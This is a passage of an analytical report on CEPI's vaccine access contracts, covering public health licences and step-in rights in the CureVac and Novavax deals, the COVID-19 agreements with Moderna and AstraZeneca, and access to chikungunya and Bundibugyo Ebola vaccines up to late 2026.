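CEPI loses the licence if CureVac ends the contract because CEPI breached it and did not correct the breach. If CEPI fails to pay as a direct result of a donor's delay, the contract treats the failure as an event beyond CEPI's control, not as a breach. Without this exception, the termination clause could have been a serious risk for a fund that relies on government pledges.

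Suing for compensation would achieve little in most cases. The contract limits each side's liability to the total budget of the work packages, at most about $34 million, except for fraud, deliberate misconduct and negligence that injures or kills someone. An epidemic can do far more damage than that. CEPI's licence is more useful to CEPI than a claim for damages because the licence can lead to doses.

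### The public health licence

Step-in rights work mainly through the public health licence. CureVac granted the licence on the day it signed, so CEPI does not need the company's permission when a trigger occurs. This matters because by then the two sides may be in dispute, or a competitor may own the company.

The licence is royalty-free and non-exclusive, so CureVac can keep using the technology itself. CEPI must pay any fees due to outside patent owners. CureVac also promises not to sue CEPI or its sublicensees over any technology it controls, including technology outside the licence, so it cannot use an unlisted patent to block a vaccine.

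| Question | CureVac, 2019 | Novavax, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Which vaccines does the licence cover? | Vaccines for listed epidemic diseases, including Lassa and chikungunya | The COVID-19 vaccine, also for use against related coronaviruses |
| Where can people use them? | Countries with an outbreak or at risk of one | Worldwide |
| Can CEPI use the licence before a regulator approves the vaccine? | Yes | No |
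| Who chooses the new manufacturer? | CEPI and CureVac together, with arbitration if they disagree | Novavax proposes one, but CEPI can choose alone if talks with it fail |

The restriction to affected countries is loose. CureVac's contract counts any unusual rise in cases as an outbreak, and a country at risk qualifies even if it has no cases yet. The list of diseases is a tighter restriction. CEPI's rights extend to newly discovered viruses, but generally not if CureVac has a commercial interest in them or already works on them with the Gates Foundation. CureVac had signed an access agreement with the foundation in 2015, four years before its deal with CEPI, so CEPI could get only the rights that the earlier agreement left available.

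Five kinds of event allow CEPI to use the CureVac licence:

- CureVac fails to develop the vaccine as agreed, or makes too little effort to reach a milestone, and does not correct this in time.
- An outbreak occurs or threatens, and CureVac declines to act or cannot supply enough doses in time at an appropriate cost.
- After the project, production costs more than public agencies consider affordable.
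- Safety or quality problems threaten the future of the vaccine or the manufacturing system.
- CEPI ends the contract because of CureVac's breach or insolvency.

The first trigger has an exception for failures with a reasonable scientific, safety or regulatory cause. CureVac keeps control if its vaccine does not protect monkeys, but not if it shelves a good vaccine to work on something more profitable. The exception is sensible because companies could not accept a contract that penalized them for ordinary scientific failure.

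Novavax's licence is harder to use. CEPI can use it only after a trigger occurs, such as a serious breach by Novavax or a refusal to take on additional work that CEPI requests. CEPI must not be in serious breach itself, and at least one regulator must already have approved the vaccine, if only for emergency use. If Novavax had abandoned the vaccine after a successful phase 2 trial, before any regulator had approved it, CEPI could not have used the licence to finish it.

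CEPI would have had to rely on the termination clauses instead. In some cases, these require Novavax to hand over its materials and regulatory applications and to teach another manufacturer the process. The new manufacturer would then have had the know-how but no licence to the patents, whereas the usual problem is having a licence without the know-how.

### Getting the know-how out

CureVac must prepare a package of technical material that another manufacturer could use to make the vaccine. It must keep the package up to date, especially each time it requests money from CEPI, and release it immediately when CEPI uses the licence. Tying the updates to payments is clever because CureVac has to write down its methods while it still wants money from CEPI, rather than during a dispute, when it would have every reason to do so slowly and badly.

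Novavax's contract requires a plan for continuing the work without the company. The plan must cover the storage of key biological materials, for which the contract suggests a commercial deposit service, and identify a collaborator that could take over. Novavax must also settle on at least one backup manufacturer before phase 2 begins. The backup manufacturer is probably the better protection, because a company already making the vaccine can continue, while one that first sees the instructions during an outbreak may need months to produce a usable dose.

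A company can still dispute whether a trigger has occurred. CureVac and CEPI would settle such a dispute by arbitration in London, with one arbitrator during an outbreak and three at other times. If an outbreak occurs or threatens during the arbitration, CEPI can use the licence to respond to it. Without this clause, CureVac could stop CEPI from using the licence by prolonging the dispute until the outbreak was over.

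### MSF's objection to the triggers

In August 2019, MSF objected that the triggers were too narrow to keep vaccines affordable. It had to judge them from CEPI's template and summaries, because CureVac's contract did not become public until 2020.

The contract largely supports MSF's objection. The affordability trigger applies when the *cost of production* "exceeds the level public service agencies agree is affordable", and the contract does not mention the selling price. If public agencies consider $5 a dose affordable, and CureVac makes the vaccine for $4 but sells it for $12, the trigger does not apply because the production cost is below $5. CEPI and CureVac also still had to agree on the economic criteria for affordability, which gave the company a say in when the trigger would apply.

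CEPI has a better case during an outbreak, when it can use the licence if CureVac does not supply enough doses at an "appropriate cost". An arbitrator could read that phrase as including the price buyers pay, but the contract does not define it. The clause also does not help a health ministry that wants to vaccinate nurses between outbreaks.

CEPI responded to such criticism in 2019 and again in 2024 by saying that terms must fit each partner. The two contracts do differ in ways that suit the projects. Missed milestones matter most for an early Lassa vaccine, while Novavax had to deliver large quantities quickly. Terms could vary so much that, according to Public Citizen, CEPI's first COVID-19 agreements with Moderna and Inovio included no licence or step-in rights, which CEPI left to later agreements.

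But differences between companies do not explain why price is missing from the triggers. CEPI could have used the same trigger in every contract, a price above production cost plus an agreed margin, and negotiated the margin with each company. A start-up with high costs might get 30% and a large manufacturer 10%. If a company refused to agree to any margin, CEPI would have known that it was unwilling to accept this kind of price limit.

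CEPI could also enforce a price limit that had no trigger of its own for the licence. If CureVac had agreed to a maximum price and then charged more, CEPI could have treated this as a serious breach, ended the contract if CureVac did not correct it, and used the licence. The main thing missing from the CureVac contract is therefore a clear price limit. CEPI asked for such limits more often in the following years.

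### What the 2023 framework added

In its Equitable Access Framework of May 2023, CEPI describes contract terms as building blocks that it combines differently for each project. Some are essential for one vaccine but only desirable for another, depending on the size of the investment, whether other funders are involved and how much bargaining power CEPI has. CEPI judges the result across all its contracts, so it can accept weaker supply terms from one company if another makes up for them. This is reasonable when both companies are working on the same disease, but strong terms for a Nipah vaccine don't help people who need a Lassa vaccine.

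Each contract must now include an access plan with specific, measurable goals. CEPI checks these goals at the same reviews where it decides whether to give a project more money, and it can end a project that is unlikely to meet them. If a vaccine is becoming too expensive to make or needs colder storage than rural clinics can provide, CEPI can act before the company has designed its factory for that version of the vaccine.

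The cost-plus limit that CEPI now seeks for low- and middle-income countries would fill the gap in CureVac's contract. The accompanying rule, which gives Gavi the lowest price charged in any of those countries, protects a large buyer but can discourage discounts. If a company wants to sell 50,000 doses cheaply to Sierra Leone, it has to offer the same price to Gavi, which may want two million, so it may decide not to offer Sierra Leone the discount.

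On supply, CEPI's goal is that people at risk in poorer countries get vaccines "no later than" others facing a similar risk. The 2018 policy put people near an outbreak first. Equal timing is easier to negotiate with a company that also has customers in Europe, but it protects people in poorer countries less if a rich country with a few cases wants the same doses.

CEPI acknowledges in the framework that step-in rights have limits. Multinational companies and developers of vaccine platforms resist them, much as they did in 2018. The rights are also difficult to use if the company carries on without CEPI, or if CEPI lacks the money to continue the project, since a licence does not pay for a factory or a phase 3 trial.

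CEPI has therefore begun to ask for a "first right to fund", which gives it the first chance to pay for a vaccine's further development, manufacture and deployment. Suppose a company finishes phase 2 and needs $60 million for a larger trial. CEPI can offer the money before other funders and attach new access terms. Companies are likely to find this easier to accept than a licence, because they keep control of their technology. But CEPI can use the right only if it has the $60 million, and its fundraising shortfall makes that less certain. The right would also give CEPI little influence over a company that can pay for the trial on its own.

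The framework describes contracts as based on the 2018 policy, and the Equitable Access Committee's current terms still refer to that policy. CEPI may have edited the text since 2018, but it does not appear to have replaced the policy with one under another name.

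## What the access terms delivered during COVID-19

CEPI's revised access policy was barely a year old when COVID-19 appeared. On 23 January 2020, when there were 581 confirmed cases worldwide, CEPI announced its first three vaccine projects. By November it had promised $1.1 billion to nine candidates. Several of the vaccines worked, but most people in poor countries waited a long time for them. In April 2022, seventeen months after the first vaccinations, CEPI reported that 65% of people worldwide had received at least one dose, compared with about 16% in low-income countries.

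CEPI's contracts explain only part of that gap. Governments bought up early supplies and restricted exports, and CEPI had no authority over those governments. But it did choose what to ask of each company, and the results varied widely.

### How COVAX depended on CEPI's contracts

COVAX was a partnership without legal personality, so it could not sign contracts. CEPI paid for vaccine development and factory capacity, Gavi bought the doses, the World Health Organization (WHO) worked out how countries should share them, and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, shipped them. Richer countries were supposed to buy their own doses through COVAX, while donors subsidised doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021, starting with enough for a fifth of each participating country's population.

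CEPI contributed a right of first refusal, which required a company to offer COVAX the doses that came from CEPI's investment before selling them to anyone else. In late 2020, CEPI's general counsel, Wilder, estimated in *Equitable access to vaccines is the best way out of COVID-19* that this right could cover more than a billion doses if every funded vaccine succeeded.

If CEPI paid for a production line, the company had to offer the doses made on it to COVAX, but Gavi still had to agree on a price and find the money. This requirement did not cover doses from a line that the US government had paid for.

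To save time, CEPI signed many of its COVID-19 agreements in two steps. In Step 1 it paid a small sum quickly and asked for broad promises on access. In Step 2 it paid much more and asked for detailed terms, usually including a public health licence. The plan depended on the company still wanting CEPI's money at Step 2.

### Five agreements compared

Seven vaccines that CEPI supported have been approved in at least one country, and WHO has given four of them the emergency use listing that COVAX required before distributing a vaccine. The table compares five agreements, drawing mainly on Public Citizen's November 2020 analysis and on *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships of Equitable Vaccine Access* (Halabi, Gostin and colleagues, 2023), a study whose researchers had access to the confidential contracts. The amounts listed for CEPI are the most it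 agreed to pay.

| Awardee | CEPI's money | Other public money | Main access terms known | Doses for poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | $1 million | US government paid for development through to approval | Follow CEPI's access policy; agree on an access plan later; no licence | No announced sales to them by November 2020 |
| CureVac | $15.3 million, after $34 million for its manufacturing system in 2019 | German government bought a stake | Public health licence; tiered prices | None; CureVac withdrew the vaccine in 2021 |
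| Novavax | $399 million | $1.6 billion from the US | Public health licence; "reasonable" price; a share of doses for COVAX | 1.1 billion promised to COVAX; Halabi and colleagues give no figure for deliveries |
| Oxford/AstraZeneca | $384 million | US and UK governments also paid | No profit during the pandemic; 300 million doses for COVAX; CEPI can audit the price | About 1.7 billion by January 2022, mostly outside COVAX |
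| Clover | $328 million | No large outside award reported | CEPI-funded doses available to COVAX | None through COVAX by April 2022, as WHO had not listed the vaccine |

CureVac had accepted some of the strictest publicly known terms. Halabi and colleagues add a detail missing from the redacted contract. CureVac had to charge less in poorer countries, and could not charge CEPI's buyers more than its lowest price for a similar order from a country of similar income. This would have kept CureVac from overcharging one poor country relative to another, but the company could still have charged all of them a high price. The clause never mattered, because the vaccine protected too few people in its main trial.

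Novavax's vaccine worked, but it came late. Think Global Health credits CEPI's contract for the company's promise to supply COVAX with 1.1 billion doses. WHO listed the vaccine in December 2021, a year after vaccination had begun in rich countries. In April 2022, CEPI counted agreements for about three billion doses from the developers it had supported, but global demand was already falling, so promised doses were worth far less than in early 2021.

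### What a million dollars could ask of Moderna

CEPI paid for the first batches of Moderna's vaccine for human trials, which the US National Institutes of Health ran. CEPI's staff told the Equitable Access Committee that the contract had a short section on access. Moderna had to follow CEPI's access policy and, within six months, develop an access plan with CEPI as part of a fuller agreement. CEPI left licensing and step-in rights for that agreement. But the US government had taken over the costs, Moderna received no more CEPI money for the vaccine, and CEPI and Moderna do not appear to have signed the fuller agreement.

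The six months would have ended in late July 2020. That month the *Financial Times* reported that Moderna planned to prioritize the United States and other rich countries. By November, according to Public Citizen, the company had announced sales to Canada, Israel, Switzerland, Qatar and the United States, but none to a poorer country. It was asking $64 to $74 for two doses in smaller orders, while COVAX was planning on an average of about $21.

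Public Citizen said Moderna appeared to be violating CEPI's principle that vaccines go first to where they are needed, regardless of ability to pay. It did not claim to have proved a breach of contract. It had read CEPI's minutes and Moderna's announcements but not the contract, and could not tell what Moderna was legally required to do.

Moderna could have argued that the United States was in need, since nearly every country had an outbreak in 2020 and the American one was among the worst. CEPI had written its definition of equitable access for an outbreak in one region, where it is clear who should come first. Moderna's price is harder to reconcile with the principle, since few poor countries could have paid it. The company promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, but another manufacturer would also have needed its know-how. In May 2021 Moderna agreed to sell doses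 to COVAX, after rich countries had reserved much of its early supply.

Could CEPI have obtained more for a million dollars? A company that cares only about money should accept a condition if the grant is worth more than the income it expects to lose:

G > p × N × L

Here *G* is the value of the grant, *p* the chance that the vaccine succeeds, *N* the number of doses the company must sell at cost, and *L* the profit it gives up on each dose. Moderna's lowest quoted price was $32 a dose, so if a dose cost $5 to make (an invented figure), *L* would be $27.

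| Grant | Chance of success | Most doses the company would promise at cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10% | 370,000 |
| $1 million | 90% | 41,000 |
| $383 million | 10% | 142 million |

Paying early strengthened CEPI's bargaining position, because a company gives up little by making a promise about a vaccine that will probably fail. But even at that stage, a million dollars would have bought discounted vaccine for only about 185,000 people.

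A rival funder weakens CEPI's bargaining position further. If the US government will pay for the same work without asking for doses for other countries, Moderna loses only the speed that CEPI's grant adds by refusing it. That speed may have been worth a lot in January 2020, because the money let Moderna begin human trials quickly, but by summer it was probably worth close to nothing.

CEPI could have asked Moderna for a guaranteed share of doses instead of a discount. A right for COVAX to buy one dose in twenty at Moderna's normal price would have cost the company little income, and CEPI could have put it in the January contract as a fallback in case no fuller agreement followed. COVAX would still have needed money for expensive doses, but it would not have had to wait for Moderna to supply its other customers first.

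People within CEPI disagreed about the light access terms in its Step 1 agreements. Some told outside reviewers that CEPI could have demanded modest concessions even when nobody knew the eventual price or number of doses. Others defended the terms because the world needed a working vaccine under any circumstances and CEPI had to support every promising one. The need for speed is a good reason not to spend weeks negotiating a licence in an emergency, but a weaker reason for leaving out a short standard clause that CEPI could have drafted before the pandemic.

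In at least one case, CEPI did tie doses to its share of the costs. Its agreement with the University of Queensland and the Australian company CSL said that CEPI and CSL would divide the doses according to what each had contributed, and that CEPI's part would go to COVAX. CEPI also had first refusal on any surplus doses beyond CSL's share. The vaccine never reached the market. Under the same rule, CEPI would have received a fifth of Novavax's doses, since it provided up to $399 million and the United States provided $1.6 billion. If the United States had also spent $1.6 billion on Moderna, CEPI would have received about 62,000 of the first 100 million doses for the $1 million it gave the company.

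### Why Oxford's small grant led further

CEPI's first COVID-19 grant to the University of Oxford, in March 2020, was $1.1 million, almost the same amount as its first grant to Moderna. But in June CEPI agreed to pay AstraZeneca, Oxford's commercial partner, up to $383 million to set up production. In return, COVAX would get 300 million doses at no profit during the pandemic, and CEPI could audit AstraZeneca's calculation that it made no profit. COVAX paid around $2.50 a dose, less than a tenth of Moderna's lowest quoted price.

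The second payment gave CEPI bargaining power that it never had with Moderna. Oxford's own wishes mattered at least as much. The university had invented the vaccine and could choose which company would make it. Its contract required AstraZeneca to give poorer countries priority and forgo profit during the pandemic. Halabi and colleagues write that Oxford's agreement with CEPI shaped that contract. They also attribute AstraZeneca's no-profit promise largely to the demands of its university partners and their supporters. CEPI and Oxford already knew each other well because CEPI had funded the university's vaccine technology for use against MERS, Lassa and Nipah. It is impossible to say how much Oxford would have demanded without CEPI.

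By mid-November 2021, manufacturers had supplied two billion doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, about two-thirds of them to low- and lower-middle-income countries. COVAX had delivered just over 175 million doses, which was roughly 13% of the AstraZeneca doses that reached those countries and well under the 300 million in CEPI's deal.

Most of the benefit came from a low price and a large number of factories. AstraZeneca had shared its technology with manufacturers in India, Argentina, South Korea and several other countries, and India, a lower-middle-income country, probably accounts for a large part of the total. CEPI can claim only some of the credit. Applicants to its February 2020 funding call had to be willing to transfer their technology to other manufacturers, and Oxford was one of the recipients, but the $383 million went towards production in Europe.

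The vaccine saved an estimated six million lives in its first year, according to Halabi and colleagues. CEPI would be right to call this the best result of its COVID-19 work, but it depended heavily on a university that wanted much the same thing.

### What the reviewers could see

CEPI commissioned the most detailed review of these agreements. It chose the O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University, through a competitive process and published the institute's report in April 2022. The reviewers read 28 agreements with 17 partners, along with minutes of CEPI's board and committees. CEPI staff also arranged ten interviews for them with nine people, all of whom were CEPI staff or members of the Equitable Access Committee.

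The contracts and interviews gave the reviewers excellent evidence of what CEPI had asked for, but much less of what happened afterwards. They did not interview anyone from a vaccine company, Gavi or a health ministry waiting for doses. Halabi and colleagues, who include members of the review team, acknowledge this gap in their 2023 paper. The paper uses the same contracts and interviews, so its agreement with the review is not independent confirmation.

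The reviewers judged CEPI's agreements with universities and with smaller, newer companies the most successful, based on their terms rather than doses delivered. But the vaccine that reached the most people in poorer countries came from AstraZeneca, one of the largest companies on the list. In that arrangement, a university set the conditions and a multinational could manufacture on a huge scale.

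The contracts' wording also varied. One company might promise an "affordable" price, while another agreed to supply only if it would "suffer no financial loss". The reviewers warned that such phrases could lead to different outcomes, and that broad terms such as "reasonable" and "best efforts" rely on trust between the parties. More specific terms, particularly on sharing commercial benefits, might give CEPI more leverage in a later pandemic.

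They made more than a dozen recommendations. CEPI's replies to some of the main ones, published with the review, show where it was willing to bind itself:

| Recommendation | CEPI's reply |
|---|---|
| Put someone responsible for access in each joint monitoring group | Agreed; access became a standing agenda item |
| Appoint an officer to check that awardees publish their results | Agreed |
| Keep CEPI involved in price negotiations | Already standard in new agreements |
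| Turn the list of possible access terms into a checklist | Will use the list to track awardees, but will not make terms uniform |
| Consider a civil-society or additional developing-country member for the Equitable Access Committee | No reserved seat; CEPI chooses board members for their competence |
| Write template access clauses for subcontractors and other third parties | Not addressed |

The monitoring change fills a gap. The groups' meetings had mostly dealt with operations, and some had only one person from CEPI and one from the company. An access problem could easily go unaddressed until the vaccine was ready, when the company had less reason to solve it.

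CEPI's silence on template clauses is more surprising, because the company that signs with CEPI is often not the one that makes the doses. AstraZeneca sold a vaccine that Oxford had invented, and other manufacturers produced much of it. If each of them has to accept the same access clause, Oxford's commitment also binds manufacturers in other countries. Without a template clause, CEPI depends on its awardee to negotiate good access terms with them.

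Public Citizen obtained only the redacted Novavax and CureVac contracts and pieced together the other terms from minutes, press releases and company filings, so its readings are more speculative than the O'Neill reviewers', especially on other companies. But it asked whether a company had kept its promise, which the O'Neill reviewers mostly did not. They had the Moderna agreement, but they didn't say in their published report what it required or whether Moderna complied.

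CEPI also commissioned a broader evaluation of its first five years from the consultancy Cambridge Economic Policy Associates (CEPA), overseen by a committee of outside experts. In *CEPI Publishes Independent Outcome Evaluation of CEPI 1.0*, CEPI's chief executive, Hatchett (2022), reported that CEPA considered CEPI's basic idea proven. He said CEPA also found that CEPI had fallen short in dealing with obstacles after development, working with multinationals and poorer countries, and raising money. Hatchett did not agree with every point but called the assessment fair. He thought it too early to judge the final effect of many projects.

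That caution is reasonable for a Lassa vaccine still in trials. It is less reasonable for COVID-19 vaccines, because by 2022 it was already possible to count how many doses each company had delivered and to whom. Neither CEPI's review of the agreements nor the later paper compares those counts with the terms of each contract.

### Did CEPI ever use a public health licence?

There is no public sign that CEPI used its licences. The O'Neill reviewers describe them as one of the stronger protections in the Step 2 agreements, but neither they nor Halabi and colleagues report that CEPI used one. In a joint letter that asked for answers by January 2021, Human Rights Watch, MSF, Public Citizen and Amnesty International urged CEPI to use its licences to increase the supply of affordable vaccines. Usher reported in *The Lancet* in 2021 that CEPI maintained its contracts contained sanctions for companies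 that broke their promises on access.

The licences would have been hard to use when they were most needed. CEPI could not use the Novavax licence until a regulator approved the vaccine near the end of 2021, so it had no effect for most of the year when vaccines were scarcest. Novavax had also begun sharing its technology with manufacturers in India, South Korea and Japan by November 2020, so CEPI had less to gain from choosing a manufacturer itself.

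CureVac's licence had no such restriction, but its vaccine did not work well enough to be worth having a second company make it. CEPI's right to object to some of CureVac's sales came closer to being tested. In 2020 the company was negotiating to supply the European Union with up to 405 million doses. Public Citizen thought CEPI might be able to block that kind of sale, but the vaccine failed before it mattered whether CEPI could.

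CEPI had no licence to Moderna's vaccine. Such a licence would have been far more valuable, because the vaccine worked, it was ready early, and few companies knew how to make one like it.

An unused licence can still influence a company that wants to keep control, and this may have helped in private negotiations, though the review gives no example. CEPI's COVID-19 record provides little evidence of whether the licences work. Novavax's vaccine succeeded, but CEPI could not use its licence for it during the worst of the shortage.

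### What better contracts could have changed

Rich governments had the most influence over who received the first vaccines. By March 2021 the United States had contracts for more than a billion doses, all for its own population. Most wealthy countries bought directly from manufacturers, though COVAX's founders had hoped they would buy through it. Halabi and colleagues report that nearly 85% of the doses administered went to people in high- and upper-middle-income countries. The larger companies had little reason to take CEPI's money, because governments offered more with fewer conditions.

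Stronger access terms with Moderna would have helped, but less than the dispute might suggest. By November 2020 Moderna had announced firm sales of 124.5 million doses to the three buyers that disclosed their orders, rising to as many as 560.5 million if they exercised all their options. A clause reserving a tenth of those doses for COVAX would have given it between 12 and 56 million. COVAX had shipped about 1.1 billion doses by mid-January 2022, 900 million short of its end-2021 target, so the clause would have closed between 1% and 6% of the gap.

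Those twelve million doses would have been especially valuable if they had arrived in early 2021, when many poor countries had almost no vaccine. They were enough for six million nurses, doctors and other health workers. Early delivery was the main thing CEPI could have bargained for, because money alone could not buy it once other governments had reserved the first doses.

India restricted vaccine exports in March 2021, when COVAX was relying on doses made there. No term in a CEPI contract could have overridden those restrictions, because a manufacturer has to obey its own government. A funder can only limit the damage by spreading production over several countries. CEPI did some of this by reserving factory space at SK Bioscience in South Korea, which could make Novavax's vaccine and others.

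CEPI also had some influence through supplies that were hard to find elsewhere. It bought enough glass vials to hold two billion doses and lent the American company Dynavax money to produce an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response to a vaccine. CEPI could then direct the adjuvant to developers it funded, such as Clover. A company with plenty of government money may still need an ingredient or a factory slot. The O'Neill reviewers expect fierce competition in the next pandemic for technologies that developers can quickly adapt to a new virus, and they see CEPI's value mainly in help with supplies and manufacturing.

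Halabi and colleagues suggest that CEPI also sign three-way agreements with developers and governments. A government that hosts a factory could promise not to block the export of doses CEPI had paid for. Governments would be reluctant to sign during an emergency, and might break the promise if their own people were dying. But between pandemics, when a country wants CEPI to invest in a new factory, CEPI could ask for the promise in return.

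## Access to CEPI-funded vaccines for chikungunya and Ebola

During the COVID-19 pandemic, poor countries waited for vaccines largely because rich countries had bought the early doses. CEPI's founders were concerned with two other problems, that hardly anyone would buy some vaccines and that others would not be ready when an outbreak began. The obstacles to vaccine access for chikungunya and the Bundibugyo form of Ebola are closer to these. US regulators approved a chikungunya vaccine in 2023, yet few people in the worst affected countries have received it. When the Bundibugyo epidemic began in May 2026, there was no vaccine against it.

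### Valneva's partners in Brazil and India

Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. The pain can last for years, but the disease rarely kills. Brazil recorded more than 127,000 cases and 125 deaths in 2025, according to Correio Braziliense's *Butantan já pode fabricar vacina contra chikungunya* (2026). Travellers from rich countries also want protection, which makes tiered pricing more practical than it is for Lassa.

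The Franco-Austrian company Valneva developed Ixchiq, the first licensed chikungunya vaccine, with CEPI's support. In July 2024 CEPI agreed to give another $41.3 million, partly from the European Union, to widen access in low- and middle-income countries. Valneva worked with two manufacturers that could supply those countries. The Instituto Butantan, a public institute in São Paulo, would produce the vaccine for Brazil. The Serum Institute of India, the largest vaccine maker by doses, received an exclusive licence for Asia in December 2024 (CEPI, *Valneva expands access to Asia for its chikungunya vaccine with Serum*, 2024).

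Serum's licence lasted a year. The two companies ended it by mutual agreement on 31 December 2025, and Valneva (2025) said it wanted direct control over supply and sales in high-risk countries to speed up access. During 2026, however, Valneva cut its workforce, made less vaccine and lost €84.6 million in nine months (Valneva, 2026). It is therefore unlikely to supply Asia faster than Serum could have, unless Serum had lost interest.

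The transfer to Brazil has gone further. On 4 May 2026 the Brazilian regulator, Anvisa, authorised Butantan to formulate the vaccine and fill the vials. Butantan's director, Esper Kallás, told reporters that the institute could now offer the public health system a lower price, but he did not give a figure. Butantan still relies on Valneva for the active ingredient, so if Valneva ran out of money, Butantan could fill vials only until its stock of the ingredient was gone.

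### Safety decisions and weak sales

In August 2025 US regulators suspended Ixchiq's licence because of serious adverse events, mostly in older people with other illnesses. Valneva withdrew its US application in January 2026. Anvisa had approved the vaccine for all adults in April 2025, the first approval in a country where chikungunya is endemic, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Anvisa later restricted the vaccine to people aged 18 to 59 and excluded those with more than two other medical conditions, according to slides from a French infectious disease conference (JNI (2026)).

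Regulators had good reason to be cautious, but their decisions removed much of the market that could have supported low prices elsewhere. Ixchiq's sales fell from €7.5 million in the first half of 2025 to €4.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to RTTNews' *Valneva Reports Five-Year Antibody Persistence For Chikungunya Vaccine IXCHIQ* (2026). The 2025 figure included US sales and doses for La Réunion, a French island that had an outbreak, while the 2026 figure included the first shipments of active ingredient to Butantan.

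Valneva earned far more from getting Ixchiq approved than from selling it. In 2024 it sold the priority review voucher it had received for the approval, which brought in €90.8 million (Valneva (2025)), twelve times the vaccine's sales in the first half of 2025. Because Valneva received the voucher for the approval, this income did not depend on anyone in Brazil getting a dose. CEPI's contract with CureVac gave CEPI a claim on part of any such voucher.

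### Who has received the chikungunya vaccine

Brazil began vaccinating people against chikungunya through its public health system in February 2026, in a pilot programme covering ten municipalities. Valneva promised to donate up to 500,000 doses, and the programme aimed to reach 20% to 40% of the adults it targeted (Valneva (2026)). Nearly 80,000 people had received the vaccine when the programme ended in October. That is about 16% of the maximum donation, and fewer than the number of chikungunya cases Brazil recorded in 2025.

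Valneva also needed the pilot to satisfy regulators. The European Medicines Agency and others required the company to confirm that the vaccine works in ordinary use, and the Brazilian programme supplies the data. The donated doses are therefore weak evidence that CEPI's access terms changed what the company did.

Brazil has no date for regular vaccination. In August 2026 its health ministry said it was using the vaccine only in the pilot, according to Agência Einstein's *Novas vacinas contra chikungunya avançam no Brasil* (2026). A national commission must find the vaccine safe, effective and worth its cost before regular vaccination can begin. The ministry also has a reason to wait, because the company Eurofarma applied in June to sell a rival vaccine that contains no live virus and may be safer for older people.

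This could happen even if Valneva has kept its promises. A duty to supply a vaccine at an affordable price applies only when somebody orders it, so if Brazil's ministry orders none, Valneva can meet the duty without delivering a dose. Step-in rights would not help much either, because a new manufacturer would have the same shortage of customers. Better terms could have got vaccines to poor countries sooner during COVID-19, when buyers were competing for doses. Few buyers are waiting for a chikungunya vaccine, so the people who could benefit depend on a health ministry deciding that it is worth buying.

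### The Bundibugyo epidemic

Bundibugyo virus presents a different problem, because there are thousands of patients but no proven vaccine. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had more than 7,200 confirmed cases and 3,500 deaths by 13 September 2026, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling for Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *Volunteers get Ebola candidate vaccine in trial* (2026) reported an official count of 12,254 cases and 6,025 deaths by the end of November. Only the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 was larger.

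Scientists had known of the Bundibugyo virus since 2007, but it had caused only two earlier outbreaks. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) says they concentrated on the more common Zaire species, which Ervebo protects against. CEPI had funded work on related viruses, which gave it useful laboratory methods and blood samples from survivors. But CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) acknowledges that there were no substantial data on Bundibugyo for the vaccine platforms it relies on in an emergency. When CEPI chose its first three candidates on 1 June, nobody had tested a Bundibugyo vaccine in people.

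This is close to the failure CEPI was created to prevent. In its defence, CEPI cannot take a vaccine for every rare virus through phase 2, and its platform work did save time. Oxford and Moderna both gave volunteers their first doses within about three months.

Even if Oxford's vaccine had passed its phase 1 safety trial by May, it could have entered the efficacy trial in the DRC only four to seven weeks sooner. That trial, called Tumaini, began in October by testing whether Ervebo also protects against Bundibugyo, and Oxford's vaccine joined on 30 November. To start the efficacy trial in June, CEPI and its partners would also have needed a trial protocol, local staff and regulatory approval in place.

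### What each developer promised

CEPI supports five Bundibugyo vaccine candidates and says that all the agreements contain access terms. Its *Bundibugyo R&D Funding Appeal* (2026) describes these terms as agreed paths to licensing, affordable prices and timely supply when public health agencies place orders. The table shows the terms announced for three of the candidates. Its sources are CEPI (2026) for the initial funding, CEPI (2026) for Moderna's supply commitment, and Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, for the manufacturing of a candidate from the International AIDS Vaccine Initiative (IAVI). The other two candidates are from Minapharm and the company Public Health Vaccines.

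| Developer | CEPI's money | Announced access terms | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford and Serum | Up to $8.6 million initially | Rapid, affordable supply to affected countries | In the efficacy trial |
| Moderna | Up to $50 million | If licensed, at least 500,000 doses for low- and middle-income countries under "access pricing" | Doses in the DRC, about to enter the trial |
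| IAVI | Up to $3.2 million initially, plus up to $8.5 million for Hilleman Laboratories to make trial doses | Transfer to a large manufacturer if early trials succeed; affordable supply | Not in the efficacy trial |

Moderna's promise is the easiest to check because it gives a number, 500,000 doses. Its weak point is the phrase "if licensed". A full licence can take years, and Ervebo was first licensed more than four years after the trial in Guinea had shown that it worked. CEPI is aiming for emergency authorisation, which is faster. If Moderna's duty began only with a full licence, the doses might arrive after the epidemic had ended. CEPI may have worded its announcement loosely, but the contract should specify which kind of approval counts.

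"Access pricing" is vaguer. It could mean the cost-plus price that CEPI has sought for poorer countries since 2023, or only a discount from the price Moderna charges others. The "affordable" supply that Oxford and Serum promise is vague in the same way.

### Doses waiting for a trial

Serum's production may matter more than the wording of its agreement. Serum made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine within two weeks, according to Reuters' *Oxford begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*, and had them in stock by mid-July. That is already more than Moderna's guaranteed minimum. CEPI paid for production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so that doses would be ready if it did.

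The doses then waited more than four months for an efficacy trial. Researchers plan to vaccinate 200 volunteers at first and hope for early results in January 2027, according to Vidal's *Ebola* (2026). In early 2021, poor countries could not get enough doses of proven Covid-19 vaccines. The DRC, by contrast, has hundreds of thousands of Ebola vaccine doses within reach but does not know whether to use them, so a stronger supply clause would not have shortened the wait.

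If the vaccine works, the next difficulty will be finding the right people to vaccinate. The trial vaccinates contacts of confirmed patients, but Reuters reported in *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak* that only 15% of new cases in November were among contacts health workers already knew about. Fighting also keeps health teams away from some communities. Vaccination would therefore miss most of the people about to fall ill unless tracing improves or the authorities vaccinate whole districts.

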